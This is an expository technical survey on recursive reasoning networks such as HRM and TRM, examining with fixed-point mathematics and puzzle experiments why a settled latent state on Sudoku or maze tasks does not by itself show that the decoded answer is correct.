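# Whether recursive reasoning models converge on correct answers when no verifier is available

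## Recursive reasoning networks and what counts as a correct answer

A recursive reasoner is a neural network that applies one learned update to an internal state many times and then decodes an answer from that state. The best-known examples are small, with 5 to 27 million parameters, and researchers train them mostly on puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. An ordinary network passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, so easy and hard problems get the same amount of computation. A recursive reasoner can compute for longer by running the same layers again on its own state, instead of writing out intermediate steps in words as a language model can.

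Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, use a notation that fits nearly all of these networks. The problem is x, for instance a Sudoku grid laid out as a row of 81 symbols. The latent state z is the vector of numbers that the network keeps between steps. The update map F takes the current state and the problem to the next state:

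zₜ = F(zₜ₋₁; x)

A decoder g turns any state into a complete candidate answer, ŷₜ = g(zₜ; x), so an answer is available after every update. A small extra layer, the Q head, turns the state into a single number, the halting score. Training sets the parameters of the update F, the decoder and the Q head, which stay frozen at test time. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, z = F(z; x). The residual is the size of the change that one more update makes, and a small residual means the state has nearly settled.

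*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) traces current recursive reasoning networks to three older ideas. Universal Transformers reuse the same Transformer layer at every depth. Adaptive computation time adds a learned rule for when to stop. Deep equilibrium models define the output as the fixed point of a repeated layer and search for it with an equation solver.

Reusing layers seems to help a network generalize better than stacking separate ones. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, trained a network of 42 separate blocks, with 105.6 million parameters, on hard Sudoku puzzles. It fitted 93.8% of the training puzzles but solved only 2.6% of the test puzzles. A network of the same depth with two blocks, each applied 21 times, had 5 million parameters and solved 32.6% of the test puzzles.

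### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) started the present wave of work. Its network, HRM, has 27 million parameters and splits its latent state into two halves, z_L and z_H. A low-level module updates z_L and a high-level module updates z_H. Each module is a four-layer Transformer. An input network first converts the puzzle into vectors. In each cycle, the low-level module updates z_L several times while z_H stays fixed, and then the high-level module updates z_H once, using the latest z_L. In the published experiments, a forward pass has two cycles with two low-level updates each, for a total of six module evaluations. An output network then decodes the answer from z_H.

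The nesting in HRM was meant to keep the network from settling too soon. As a recurrent network nears a fixed point, its updates shrink and the remaining steps change almost nothing. In HRM, z_L settles within a cycle, and the next change in z_H makes it change again. Wang and colleagues justified the two levels by analogy with slow and fast processes in the brain, but the hierarchy turned out to matter little. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) describes a comparison in which a flat stack of eight low-level layers, run recursively, did about as well on Sudoku as the hierarchy with four layers at each level.

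The training scheme, which Wang and colleagues call deep supervision, mattered more. One forward pass is a segment, and training runs up to 16 segments on the same puzzle. After each segment, the procedure decodes an answer, compares it cell by cell with the known solution, and immediately updates the parameters. The next segment starts from the state where the last one ended, but no error signal passes back to the earlier segment. Each segment is therefore trained to reach the solution from whatever state it inherits.

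### The one-step gradient and its assumption

Training adjusts a network's parameters using the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each parameter. The standard method for recurrent networks stores every intermediate state and works backwards through them, so memory use grows with the number of state updates. Wang and colleagues avoided this growth by using a result from deep equilibrium models.

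Suppose that the state has reached a fixed point z*, so that z* = F(z*; x, θ), where θ stands for the parameters. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ and rearranging gives

∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to the state, and I − J must be invertible. The path that led to z* has dropped out, so nothing needs storing. The inverse is still expensive, but it expands into the series I + J + J² + J³ + …, and the one-step gradient keeps only the first term, I. In practice this means working backwards through the last update of each module and treating everything earlier as a constant.

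The shortcut is valid only if the state is at or near a fixed point and the discarded terms are small. Neither condition requires the fixed point to be the correct answer, because the formula gives the derivative of whichever fixed point the network has reached. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, interpret the argument as making a stronger assumption, that once the state decodes to the correct solution, the network stops changing it, but trained networks do not always do this.

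*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) argues that HRM was not justified in assuming a fixed point. HRM runs only four module evaluations before the two that carry the gradient. Wang and colleagues did plot residuals that fall over time, but for a much longer run than any in their experiments, and even there the residual of z_H stays well above zero. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's own network, training with the one-step gradient gave 56.5% accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles, while backpropagating through a full round of updates gave 87.4%. Replacing the loop with a solver that iterates to a fixed point slowed training and made the results worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau concluded that convergence is not essential to what these networks do, which makes it harder to treat convergence as a mark of success.

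### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau's network, TRM, keeps the two halves of the state but drops most of the rest. A single two-layer network, f, updates both halves. Jolicoeur-Martineau also reinterprets them, treating z_H as the current proposed answer in vector form and z_L as working memory.

1. Update the working memory six times: z_L ← f(x + z_H + z_L).
2. Update the proposed answer once: z_H ← f(z_H + z_L). The absence of x from the sum is all that distinguishes this job from the previous one.
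3. Run steps 1 and 2 three times in all. Only the third round carries a gradient, and it carries one through all seven of its updates.
4. Decode z_H, compare it with the known solution, and adjust the parameters.
5. Start again from the resulting state, for up to 16 supervised steps.

Each supervised step amounts to 42 layers of computation, so sixteen steps amount to 672. On Sudoku-Extreme, the Sudoku benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, TRM reached 87.4% and HRM 55.0%. On their maze benchmark, Maze-Hard, TRM reached 85.3% and HRM 74.5%. The two TRM scores come from different versions of the model. The Sudoku version mixes information between cells with a plain multilayer network and scores zero on the mazes. The maze version uses attention and gets 74.7% on Sudoku.

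### The halting score

Sixteen supervised steps on a puzzle that the network solved at the second are a waste, so both models learn when to move on. In HRM the Q head outputs two values, one for halting and one for continuing. The target for halting is 1 if the decoded answer equals the known solution and 0 if not. The target for continuing comes from the values at the next segment, which costs an extra forward pass. TRM drops the second value and keeps a single number q̂, with the loss

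BCE(q̂, 1[ŷ = y])

Here y is the known solution, the bracket is 1 when every cell of the answer matches it and 0 otherwise, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. Training leaves a puzzle as soon as q̂ exceeds zero, which corresponds to an estimated probability above one half. (The older adaptive computation time worked differently: as *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) points out, it blended the outputs of several steps and charged a penalty for each.)

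The halting score is a learned estimate of whether the whole answer is right, made without access to the rules. In TRM, it is a weighted sum of the numbers at a single position of the answer state (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026, *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*). It was originally meant to save training time, and both HRM and TRM ran all sixteen steps at test time regardless of the score. Later methods use it to choose between candidate answers, which makes its accuracy much more important.

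### The puzzles

Four sets of puzzles supply most of the evidence about these networks.

| Task | Grid | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 9×9 | 1,000 puzzles | 422,786 puzzles |
| Maze-Hard | 30×30 | 1,000 mazes | 1,000 mazes |
| Maze-Unique | 30×30 | 1,000 mazes | 1,000 mazes |
| Pencil Puzzle Bench | varies by study | varies by study | varies by study |

Wang and colleagues drew Sudoku-Extreme largely from puzzles that enthusiasts regard as exceptionally hard. A good conventional solver guesses and backtracks an average of 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times on a recent set of handmade puzzles. They also made sure that no test puzzle is a transformed version of a training puzzle. The network trains on about a million distinct grids, although papers on these models often emphasize the figure of 1,000 training puzzles. The larger number comes from making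 1,000 reshuffled copies of each puzzle by relabelling digits and swapping blocks of rows or columns.

In Maze-Hard the task is to mark a shortest path between two points, and every shortest path is longer than 110 steps. Huang and colleagues built an alternative, Maze-Unique, in which each maze has exactly one shortest path. They generated mazes shaped like trees, where only one route without backtracking joins any two cells. This removes the ambiguity, but it also removes the need to compare routes by length, so the task is arguably a different one. Scores on Maze-Unique depend heavily on network size. Huang and colleagues deliberately shrank their TRM to leave room for improvement, and it solved 44.9% of the mazes. Shi and colleagues trained TRM with its official settings, and each of three trained copies solved at least 99.8%.

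Pencil Puzzle Bench contains 62,231 logic puzzles of 94 types. Studies of recursive reasoners use a handful of these types. In Light Up, the solver places lamps in empty cells, and in the others, such as Nurikabe, Tapa and Heyawake, the solver shades cells. Sghaier and colleagues trained on 98,967 examples, counting augmented copies, and reported their main results on 49 test puzzles, so each puzzle changes the score by about two percentage points. Shi and colleagues used larger grids and tested on between 65 and 115 puzzles of each type.

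### Settled, rule-abiding and correct

"The network has converged", "the network has found a consistent solution" and "the network is right" are separate claims, though it is easy to mistake one for the next.

Shi and colleagues measure whether a network's state has settled by the relative residual, ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖ / ‖zₜ‖, and treat a state as nearly fixed when this falls below 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Computing the residual requires only the network's states, not the puzzle. They found settled states that decode to wrong answers, and correct answers from states that were still changing, so settling is neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct answer.

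An answer can obey some of the rules and still be wrong. A Sudoku grid may have nine different digits in every row but a repeated digit in one column. It may also satisfy every row, column and block but change one of the printed clues, since nothing in HRM's architecture forces it to copy them. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) examines 33 wrong answers from another puzzle-solving network on Maze-Hard. Thirty-one were unbroken paths from start to goal that were too long, 22 of them by two steps. Checking each cell against its neighbours would not reveal this error, because whether a path is the shortest depends on the whole maze.

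A correct answer meets all of the problem's requirements. Shi and colleagues write this as V(x, y) = 1, where V tests the answer y against the original problem x. In Sudoku-Extreme, each puzzle has a single solution, so an answer satisfies V exactly when it matches the stored solution. In Maze-Hard, an answer can satisfy V without matching the stored path. Wang and colleagues define a correct path as any valid path of minimal length, but the data set stores one path per maze, and the usual scoring compares answers with that path. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) shows a maze with two different 111-step routes, only one of which is correct under the usual scoring.

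Sghaier and colleagues scored the same TRM runs on 1,000 test mazes in two ways. Accuracy was 83.8% when the answer had to match the stored path and 90.8% when any shortest path counted. About seventy mazes, more than 40% of the apparent errors, were therefore wrong only under the stricter rule. Published Maze-Hard scores are not comparable unless they use the same scoring rule. The difference between Jolicoeur-Martineau's 85.3% and the 91.6% that Shi and colleagues report for a standard TRM is probably mostly due to the scoring rule.

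The ambiguity also affects training. The loss penalises a correct shortest path if it differs from the stored one, and the halting score is trained to mark it as a failure because the score's target is a match with the stored solution. At test time, networks trained on Maze-Unique improved when they ran for more steps, while networks trained on the original mazes stayed the same or got slightly worse. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to the ambiguity in training.

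### What it means to have no verifier

A verifier is a procedure that computes V from the problem alone, without a stored solution. Every puzzle in the table has one. A Sudoku checker inspects the 27 rows, columns and blocks, then the clues. A maze checker finds the length of the shortest path by ordinary search and compares it with the length of the proposed path. With a verifier, the trustworthiness of a settled state hardly matters, because one can run the network a hundred times and return any answer that passes. The method then needs only coverage, meaning that at least one candidate is correct. Without a verifier, it also needs selection, meaning that it returns a correct candidate. It can base that choice only on signals from the network itself, such as the halting score, the residual, or agreement between runs.

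In most of these experiments a verifier exists, but the researchers withhold it. Shi and colleagues withhold it while a method searches and picks its answer, then use it to mark the result. This is a reasonable way to study selection, since they need a verifier to report accuracy. But researchers also use known answers earlier, to train the models and choose selection rules. HRM, TRM and the halting score all learn from complete solutions. For Pencil Puzzle Bench, Sghaier and colleagues also trained on half-finished boards from the route to the solution. Shi and colleagues chose the selection rule for each task by its error on the training set.

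In this literature, a result "without a verifier" describes a network that has trained on many solved puzzles of one type and is then given a new one of the same type. Puzzle results cannot show whether this carries over to a field where nobody has the solutions. The closest these models come to such a field is ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver must infer an unstated rule from two or three example grids and apply it to a new one. No checker can confirm a proposed grid from the examples alone, so scorers compare it with a withheld answer. The training set still consists of solved puzzles.

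## What convergence proves mathematically

A standard theorem tells us when repeating an update must lead to a settled state. An update map F is a contraction if it brings every pair of states closer together by at least a fixed factor. In symbols, there is a number L below 1 such that, for all states u and v,

‖F(u; x) − F(v; x)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

Banach's theorem of 1922 states that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeated updates converge to it from any starting state. The fixed point is unique because an update leaves the distance between any two fixed points unchanged, yet must also shrink it by the factor L, so the distance is zero. Convergence follows because each change is at most L times the one before. With L = 0.9, 44 updates cut the residual to less than a hundredth of its first value.

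The proof does not depend on the decoder or the correct answer. For example, a network that ignores both the puzzle and its own state, F(z; x) = c with c constant, is a contraction with L = 0, and every run settles after one update. If c decodes to a grid full of nines, the network gives that wrong answer to every Sudoku, even though it always converges.

Brouwer's theorem gives a weaker guarantee under weaker conditions. It states that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has at least one fixed point, but it doesn't guarantee that a run will reach one. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (Daulbaev, Glazkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a recursive reasoner designed to meet these conditions. Its state consists of one probability distribution for each puzzle cell, and every update produces another state of this form. A fixed point therefore exists for every setting of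 the parameters, including the random values before training. Whether that fixed point is correct depends on training, and the trained network still settles on a stable wrong grid for a few Sudoku puzzles.

Most trained networks are probably not contractions over their whole state space. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents FPRM, a network that stops when its residual is small. Before each new pass, FPRM multiplies the state by learned factors, and small enough factors would make the update a contraction. Training does not guarantee that they stay small enough, and on some inputs the state circles within a small region without settling. Forcing a stronger contraction severely limits what the network can compute. The guarantees that matter in practice are therefore local, meaning they hold only in some region around a fixed point.

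### From a small residual to a correct answer

Huang and colleagues work out what a small residual implies inside such a region. Suppose the region contains a fixed point z* and F contracts distances there by a factor L below 1. Write r for the residual ‖F(z; x) − z‖ at the current state z. Going from z to z* by way of F(z; x) cannot be shorter than going directly, and F(z*; x) is z* itself, so

‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖z − F(z; x)‖ + ‖F(z; x) − F(z*; x)‖ ≤ r + L ‖z − z*‖

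Collecting the distance on the left gives

‖z − z*‖ ≤ r / (1 − L)

The state is at most twice the residual away from the fixed point when L = 0.5, but it can be up to a hundred times the residual away when L = 0.99. The same small residual can therefore correspond to very different distances from the fixed point in two networks.

Getting from the distance to the answer requires a fact about the decoder. For each cell, the decoder gives every symbol a score and picks the highest. Let γ be the smallest lead, over all cells, that the correct symbol has over its best rival at z*. Suppose also that no such lead changes by more than G for each unit of distance moved. Then every state closer to z* than γ/G decodes to the correct answer, and it is enough to have

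r < (1 − L) γ / G

This condition has three premises: F is a contraction near z*, z* decodes to the correct answer, and the lead γ is positive. A user could in principle estimate L and G from the network alone, but the second premise is what the user wanted convergence to establish. Nor can the user check it by measuring γ, because γ is measured from the correct symbols and can be positive only if z* already decodes to the correct answer.

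Every step of the argument still works if we replace the correct answer with whatever answer z* decodes to, and the conclusion becomes that z decodes to the same answer as z*. So without a solution, a small residual can establish only that further updates will not change the answer, which is a good reason to stop computing but not to believe the result.

Shi and colleagues prove a similar theorem that also assumes correctness. They assume that every state in a ball around a solution decodes to a valid answer, and that the update contracts distances within the ball and barely moves its centre. Every run that starts in the ball then stays there, converges to the same fixed point and is correct at every step.

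The theorem does not show that a run from the usual starting state ever enters the ball, and this gap matters in practice. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues took 431 Sudoku puzzles that a network had already solved and added a false digit to each as a tentative entry, trying 16 such entries per puzzle. When the network continued from its solved state, it ended on a valid answer every time. When it started from scratch with the same false digits, it succeeded in only 15.1% of runs. The solution was stable in both cases, but the network usually failed to reach it from a fresh start.

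### Two stable answers in one dimension

A one-number example shows all of this at once. Let the state be a single number z, hold the puzzle fixed, and let the update be

z ← tanh(2z)

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. This update has three fixed points, at 0, about +0.96 and about −0.96. Suppose the decoder maps positive states to the answer +1 and negative states to −1, and that +1 is correct. The table shows one run starting from z = 0.1 and another from z = −0.1.

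| Updates so far | Run from 0.1 | Run from −0.1 | Residual in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | −0.100 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 0.197 | −0.197 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 0.636 | −0.636 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 0.854 | −0.854 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.936 | −0.936 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 0.954 | −0.954 | 0.0030 |
| 8 | 0.957 | −0.957 | 0.00009 |

The residuals of the two runs are equal at every step and go to zero, but one run ends on the right answer and the other on the wrong one. The points near +0.96 and −0.96 are attractors, meaning that nearby states move towards them. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that end there. Here, the basin is all the positive numbers for the first attractor and all the negative numbers for the second.

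The residual bound holds in both basins. The slope of the update is at most 0.30 between 0.8 and 1, so we can use L = 0.30. After four updates, the bound puts the state within 0.082/0.70, or about 0.12, of the fixed point, and the true distance is 0.10. The slope, the residual, the distance and the winning symbol's lead over the losing one are all the same in the negative basin, so someone who saw only these numbers could not tell which run was right.

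The residual can also be small before the state has settled. At z = 0.001 the residual is 0.001, lower than in either run after six updates, yet the nearest attractor is almost one unit away. The state is near the fixed point at 0, where the slope is 2, so each update roughly doubles its distance from that point. The bound does not apply near 0 because no L below 1 exists there.

### The spectral radius

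In one dimension, the slope at a fixed point shows whether nearby states move towards it. At ±0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so each update removes roughly five-sixths of any small error. In a network with thousands of state variables, the matrix J of derivatives replaces the slope, and one update turns a small error e into approximately Je. The eigenvalues of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks errors along particular directions, and complex eigenvalues indicate rotation. The spectral radius is the largest of their absolute values. If it is below 1, small errors eventually shrink towards zero and the fixed point is an attractor, but if it is above 1, errors in at least one direction grow.

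When an eigenvalue is just below 1, the residual can be much smaller than the distance to the fixed point. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.999, one update removes a thousandth of the error, so the remaining distance is about a thousand times the residual.

Daulbaev and colleagues tested whether FPRM reaches fixed points when it stops. They ran the public version on 1,000 new Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 89% of them. None of the final states had a relative residual below 0.001, and the median was 0.031. On one puzzle they examined closely, the largest eigenvalues near the stopping point had an absolute value of about 1.04, and the update was still amplifying errors when the network returned its correct answer. Stopping at a residual threshold therefore does not guarantee that the network has converged.

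Movahedi and colleagues deal with circling states by damping the update, so that each step moves the state only a fraction η of the way to its updated value. Damping doesn't move the fixed points, but it changes each eigenvalue λ to 1 − η + ηλ. If all the eigenvalues at a fixed point have real parts below 1, a small enough η makes that point an attractor. This result doesn't depend on the decoded answer, so damping can also stabilise a wrong fixed point that the state would have left under the plain update.

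Shi and colleagues found almost no difference in stability between correct and wrong answers when they estimated spectral radii for one Sudoku network. The median spectral radius was 0.919 at 239 nearly fixed states with wrong answers and 0.918 at 424 with correct answers. They reached the correct states by giving the network a correct digit as a hint and then removing the hint. Many of the estimates had not stabilised, so small differences could be hidden, but the two distributions overlap almost completely.

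### What an update can lower without seeing the solution

Ren and Liu point out that a recursive reasoner cannot literally be reducing its training error step by step at test time, because computing that error requires the solution. Each update depends only on the current state, the puzzle and the frozen parameters, so changing the answer in the answer key would not change the run. If the updates are guaranteed to lower some quantity, that quantity can therefore depend only on what the update receives.

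In the tanh example, the distance to the correct answer +1 falls from 0.9 to 0.04 in the run from 0.1, and rises from 1.1 to 1.96 in the run from −0.1. Declaring −1 correct would swap these figures without altering either run. There is a quantity that falls in both:

E(z) = z·artanh(z) + ½ ln(1 − z²) − z²

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. It equals 0 at z = 0 and reaches its lowest value, about −0.33, at both attractors. Each run goes downhill on E, and E does not favour either answer.

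This argument has a limit, because a Sudoku puzzle determines its own solution. A quantity computed from the puzzle alone could therefore, in principle, be lowest only at the correct answer. Ren and Liu suggest a candidate of roughly this kind for HRM, the total number of surplus repeats of a digit across all rows, columns and blocks. This total is zero exactly when no row, column or block repeats a digit, but it ignores the printed clues, so a wrong grid can also score zero.

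The count of repeats can also have local minima. In an example that Ren and Liu mapped, a wrong attractor sat in a shallow local minimum, and the count rose before falling to zero along the line from there to the correct attractor. They consider it premature to claim that HRM minimises this count. Even if it did, it could still get stuck in that local minimum.

### What would make convergence evidence

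Convergence is evidence of correctness only if correct runs settle more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

odds of correct, given settled = odds of correct × P(settled | correct) / P(settled | wrong)

In the tanh example, every run from a non-zero start settles on one of the two answers, so the ratio is 1 and convergence is not evidence that the answer is correct. Only information from training, the rules or other runs can make the ratio differ from 1 or shift the odds in another way.

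Training can link convergence to correctness because the parameters were fitted to known solutions, which may have removed wrong attractors. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) followed this process in a small looped network that solved eight linear equations in eight unknowns, using arithmetic modulo 3. Early in training, the network had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong, and runs moved smoothly to the nearest one. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points lost their stability and became saddles, which attract states from some directions and repel them in at least one other. Runs then took longer, roundabout routes past the saddles and began to end at the correct solution.

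The network converged most smoothly when its answers were mostly wrong. How reliably convergence indicates a correct answer depends on the trained parameters, and measuring this requires problems with known answers. Huang and colleagues therefore describe convergence as a learned proxy for correctness.

Testing the decoded answer against the rules of the problem can supply the missing premise directly. Even a partial check, such as confirming that the printed clues are unchanged, rules out some wrong fixed points and makes the remaining ones more likely to be correct.

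Repeating a run from a different starting state is informative only if it could give a different answer. If the update is a contraction for a given puzzle, runs from all starting states end at the same point, so their agreement adds no evidence, as with the network that always returns nines. If there are several basins, runs may reach different answers, and if the puzzle has only one solution, at least one of those answers is wrong. Agreement among random starts shows that a basin is large, which favours the answer only if correct basins tend to be larger than wrong ones, and that again has to be learned from solved puzzles. Rewriting the puzzle in an equivalent form is a different kind of test because it changes the update map and possibly its fixed points.

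## The case for distrust: networks that settle on wrong answers

Trained recursive reasoners have wrong fixed points, and some runs end at them. Ren and Liu based a case for distrust on this after studying HRM on Sudoku-Extreme. They argue that HRM settles at the first fixed point it meets, right or wrong, and that its apparent reasoning is closer to guessing.

### A plateau and then a jump

Ren and Liu found that the error on a single puzzle drops quickly to a fairly low level and then stays flat for many segments of computation. After that, it either falls to zero almost at once or stays where it is until the run ends. Averaged over all the test puzzles, the error falls steadily from one segment to the next. Many puzzles whose errors drop suddenly at different times would add up to a smooth average, so the average is a poor guide to how the network solves any one of them.

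Ren and Liu also plotted the path of the latent state for individual puzzles along the two directions in which the states varied most. They sorted the paths by eye into four kinds.

| Kind of run | Path of the latent state | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches a fixed point within the first few segments | Correct |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers around one point for many segments, then leaps away and finds the solution | Correct |
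| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates without settling | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Settles on a fixed point | Wrong |

A non-trivial failure is the dangerous case for someone without a verifier, because its residual is as small as that of a success.

Ren and Liu describe HRM as guessing mainly because of its non-trivial successes. For most of such a run, HRM stays near a wrong answer without getting visibly closer to the solution, although it can reach the solution in one or two segments from a suitable state. They add that accuracy rises a great deal with extra attempts at the same puzzle, using relabelled digits or slightly different network parameters. They would expect the number of attempts to matter less if the network were working its way towards the answer.

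This argument shows less about the quality of the guesses. A blind guess would almost never solve a hard Sudoku, so HRM must use the clues quite well on its way to a fixed point. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that recurrent networks outperform networks that process the puzzle once, so the repetition helps, but how it helps is harder to establish. They could read some facts about the task from HRM's state with a linear probe, but erasing the directions the probe used had about the same effect as erasing random directions. The flat part of the error curve could therefore still hide progress that neither the decoder nor the probes detect.

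### Rival attractors

For one "non-trivial success" puzzle, Ren and Liu started HRM from many points on a plane that included both the wrong fixed point and the correct one. A clear line divided the starting states. From one side, HRM produced the solution in one or two segments. From the other, it went to the wrong point and stayed there for a long and variable number of segments, sometimes for the whole run. HRM normally starts every puzzle from the same state, so success depends partly on which side of such a line that state falls.

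This wrong point is the one mentioned earlier that sits in a shallow local minimum of the count of surplus repeats. Swapping a 5 and a 7 in the same row and block of a solved Sudoku grid creates such a minimum. The row and block still contain every digit once, but two columns now have a repeat, so the count is 2. Correcting only one of the two cells raises the count to 3, because it repairs one column but puts a duplicate digit in both the row and the block. Every other change to a single cell also raises the count, although the grid is one swap away from the solution. HRM can change all its cells at once, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how a process that relies on local improvement can get stuck on an almost correct grid.

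Calling the wrong point in a non-trivial success an attractor is a problem because HRM's update is deterministic, so a state inside an attractor's basin never leaves. A run that lingers and then escapes was never in such a basin. Lai and colleagues offer an explanation that fits these runs better. They found that slow runs in trained networks pass near saddles, where the state can linger before it moves on. States near a saddle decoded to Sudoku grids with a few repeated digits and to maze paths that ran into dead ends. If most plateaus are like this, they make the network slow rather than wrong, and running it longer should often help.

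### Failures on nearly finished puzzles

Ren and Liu also found that HRM can reach a correct answer and then lose it. They blanked out a single row or cell in completed Sudoku grids. In one example with a missing row, HRM had the right answer after each of the first two segments, then replaced it with a wrong one. In another, with one empty cell, its answer was wrong after every segment. It held a stable answer on only about 75% of these very easy puzzles, but on the hard test puzzles it never changed its answer once it had found the solution.

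Ren and Liu attribute HRM's failure to keep a good answer to its training. HRM trains only on very hard puzzles, and because no gradient passes between segments, each segment learns to solve a puzzle in one go. Nearly solved states arise only when earlier segments produce them, which happens late in training, so the network gets few examples from which it could learn to keep a good answer.

Based on this diagnosis, they added a copy of each training puzzle with a random share of the empty cells already filled in. This removed the failures on very easy puzzles and the drift away from correct answers, and it raised accuracy on the hard test puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. Puzzles with the same pattern of blanks but different digits also began to produce almost identical paths through the latent space, which suggests that the network had previously relied more on the particular digits.

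The repair makes it clear that the stability of correct answers is something a network has to learn. It also shows that instability was a small part of the trouble on hard Sudokus, since about 40% of the test puzzles still defeated the repaired network. On Maze-Hard the balance is different. HRM's successful runs there nearly always find the path in the first few segments, drifting states account for most failures, and wrong attractors are rarer. (Exact-match scoring may have counted some valid routes among those failures.)

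### Do the same failures occur in TRM?

Efstathiou and Balwani (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, studied TRM on Sudoku-Extreme and reached a similar view. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. TRM formed a hypothesis early in the run, and its features then fell into a nearly periodic pattern that mostly stabilised the hypothesis instead of improving it. Runs from different starting states separated within the first few steps and descended into different local minima. Failed runs stayed on a high-error plateau. Adding noise to the initial answer and making more attempts let the same network solve many more puzzles.

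An experiment by Shi and colleagues supports the idea that a run's outcome is decided early. They took selected Sudoku puzzles that TRM had failed to solve and disturbed the answer half of its state at different points in the run. The chance of recovering a correct answer fell sharply after only two updates.

The sudden jump appears in TRM as well. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran public TRM checkpoints on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles from a list of the hardest known. For puzzles that the attention version solved only after the usual 16 steps, the answer half of the state typically changed by 24% of its size in the step before the solution and by 88% in the step that produced it. In 99.3% of these puzzles, the change in the solving step was the largest in the run up to that point. The jump is therefore a large reorganisation of the state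 rather than a small shift that tips the last few digits.

However, the same experiment weakens the claim that failed runs are stuck. At step 16 the attention version had failed 408 of the 1,000 puzzles. When Krishna and colleagues ran it on to step 512, it solved 283 of them, typically around step 62. The version without attention, also run to step 512, solved 175 of its 256 failures. The puzzles that remained unsolved were rated no harder than the others, and if anything slightly easier. This fits the view that success depends more on an accident of the starting state than on how difficult people or conventional solvers find the puzzle.

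Illouz (2026) used this kind of test in *Resample the Answer* to set an upper limit on how many failures are trapped. A run that finds the solution when given more steps was not trapped, so only runs that still fail can be. On 1,000 random Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, up to 256 more steps recovered 73.8% of TRM's failures, which leaves at most 26.2% trapped. On five puzzle types from Pencil Puzzle Bench, the extra steps recovered only 15.6%, so up to 84.4% may be trapped. Efstathiou and Balwani's description therefore applies to at most a minority of the ordinary failures on Sudoku, but it could apply to most of them on these other puzzles.

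### What remains after very long runs

Shi and colleagues examined the failures that remain after far more computation. They gave one trained Sudoku TRM a shared budget averaging 6,400 updates per puzzle. Solved puzzles dropped out, so the unsolved ones could receive many more. The model still left 4,320 puzzles unsolved, which would be about 1% of the full test set.

Of these, 239 had nearly settled on a wrong answer, meaning their relative residual stayed below the threshold given earlier for at least 16 updates in a row. Another 4,073 kept moving irregularly, according to a standard test for chaos or a measure of how quickly small disturbances grow. The remaining eight did neither.

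Shi and colleagues tested the 239 settled failures by adding random noise to each state 16 times at each of seven sizes, from a thousandth of the length of the state vector to its full length, and then running 64 more updates. None of the 26,768 trials produced a valid answer at any point, and all of them ended on the original wrong answer. However, only 75.0% of the states returned to the neighbourhood of the original state within 64 updates at the smallest noise level, and only 6.8% did at the largest. The region of states that decode to the wrong answer is therefore much larger than the immediate surroundings of the fixed point. Disturbing the state and checking whether the final answer changed would not have revealed any of these errors.

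Failures in which the state kept moving were almost as persistent. With noise as large as the state itself, only 0.13% of trials ended on a valid answer. Nearly all the rest returned to the region where the state had been moving before, so continued movement does not necessarily mean progress.

These results seem to conflict with those of Illouz, who recovered many failures by disturbing TRM's state. Illouz replaced the answer vectors of the empty cells with new random ones, up to 16 times per puzzle. This recovered an average of 56.8% of the 37 Sudoku failures that remained after the extra steps. Doing the same to the working memory recovered 1.8%, apparently because the network quickly recomputes most of its working memory from the puzzle and the current answer. The two experiments disturbed the state differently, but the choice of puzzles probably matters too. Shi and colleagues used puzzles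 that a much longer search had already failed to solve, so the easier ones were gone.

Shi and colleagues also found that the effect of noise depends on where it is added. In another comparison, noise added to a fresh starting state solved some of the puzzles that noise added to the failed state never did. A network can therefore avoid a wrong attractor from a new start even when it could almost never escape that attractor once inside.

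### A legal grid that solves a different puzzle

One Sudoku run that Shi and colleagues describe in detail settled on a convincing wrong answer. After 512 updates, the relative residual was about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the estimated spectral radius was 0.93. The decoded grid had nine different digits in every row, column and block. But the network had overwritten one of the printed clues, and restoring it produced a grid that broke the rules.

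The network had found a legal Sudoku grid that did not solve the puzzle it was given. The grid and the correct solution have the same score on Ren and Liu's count of repeats. Comparing the answer with the printed clues reveals the error, but checking the residual, the spectral radius or the row, column and block rules does not.

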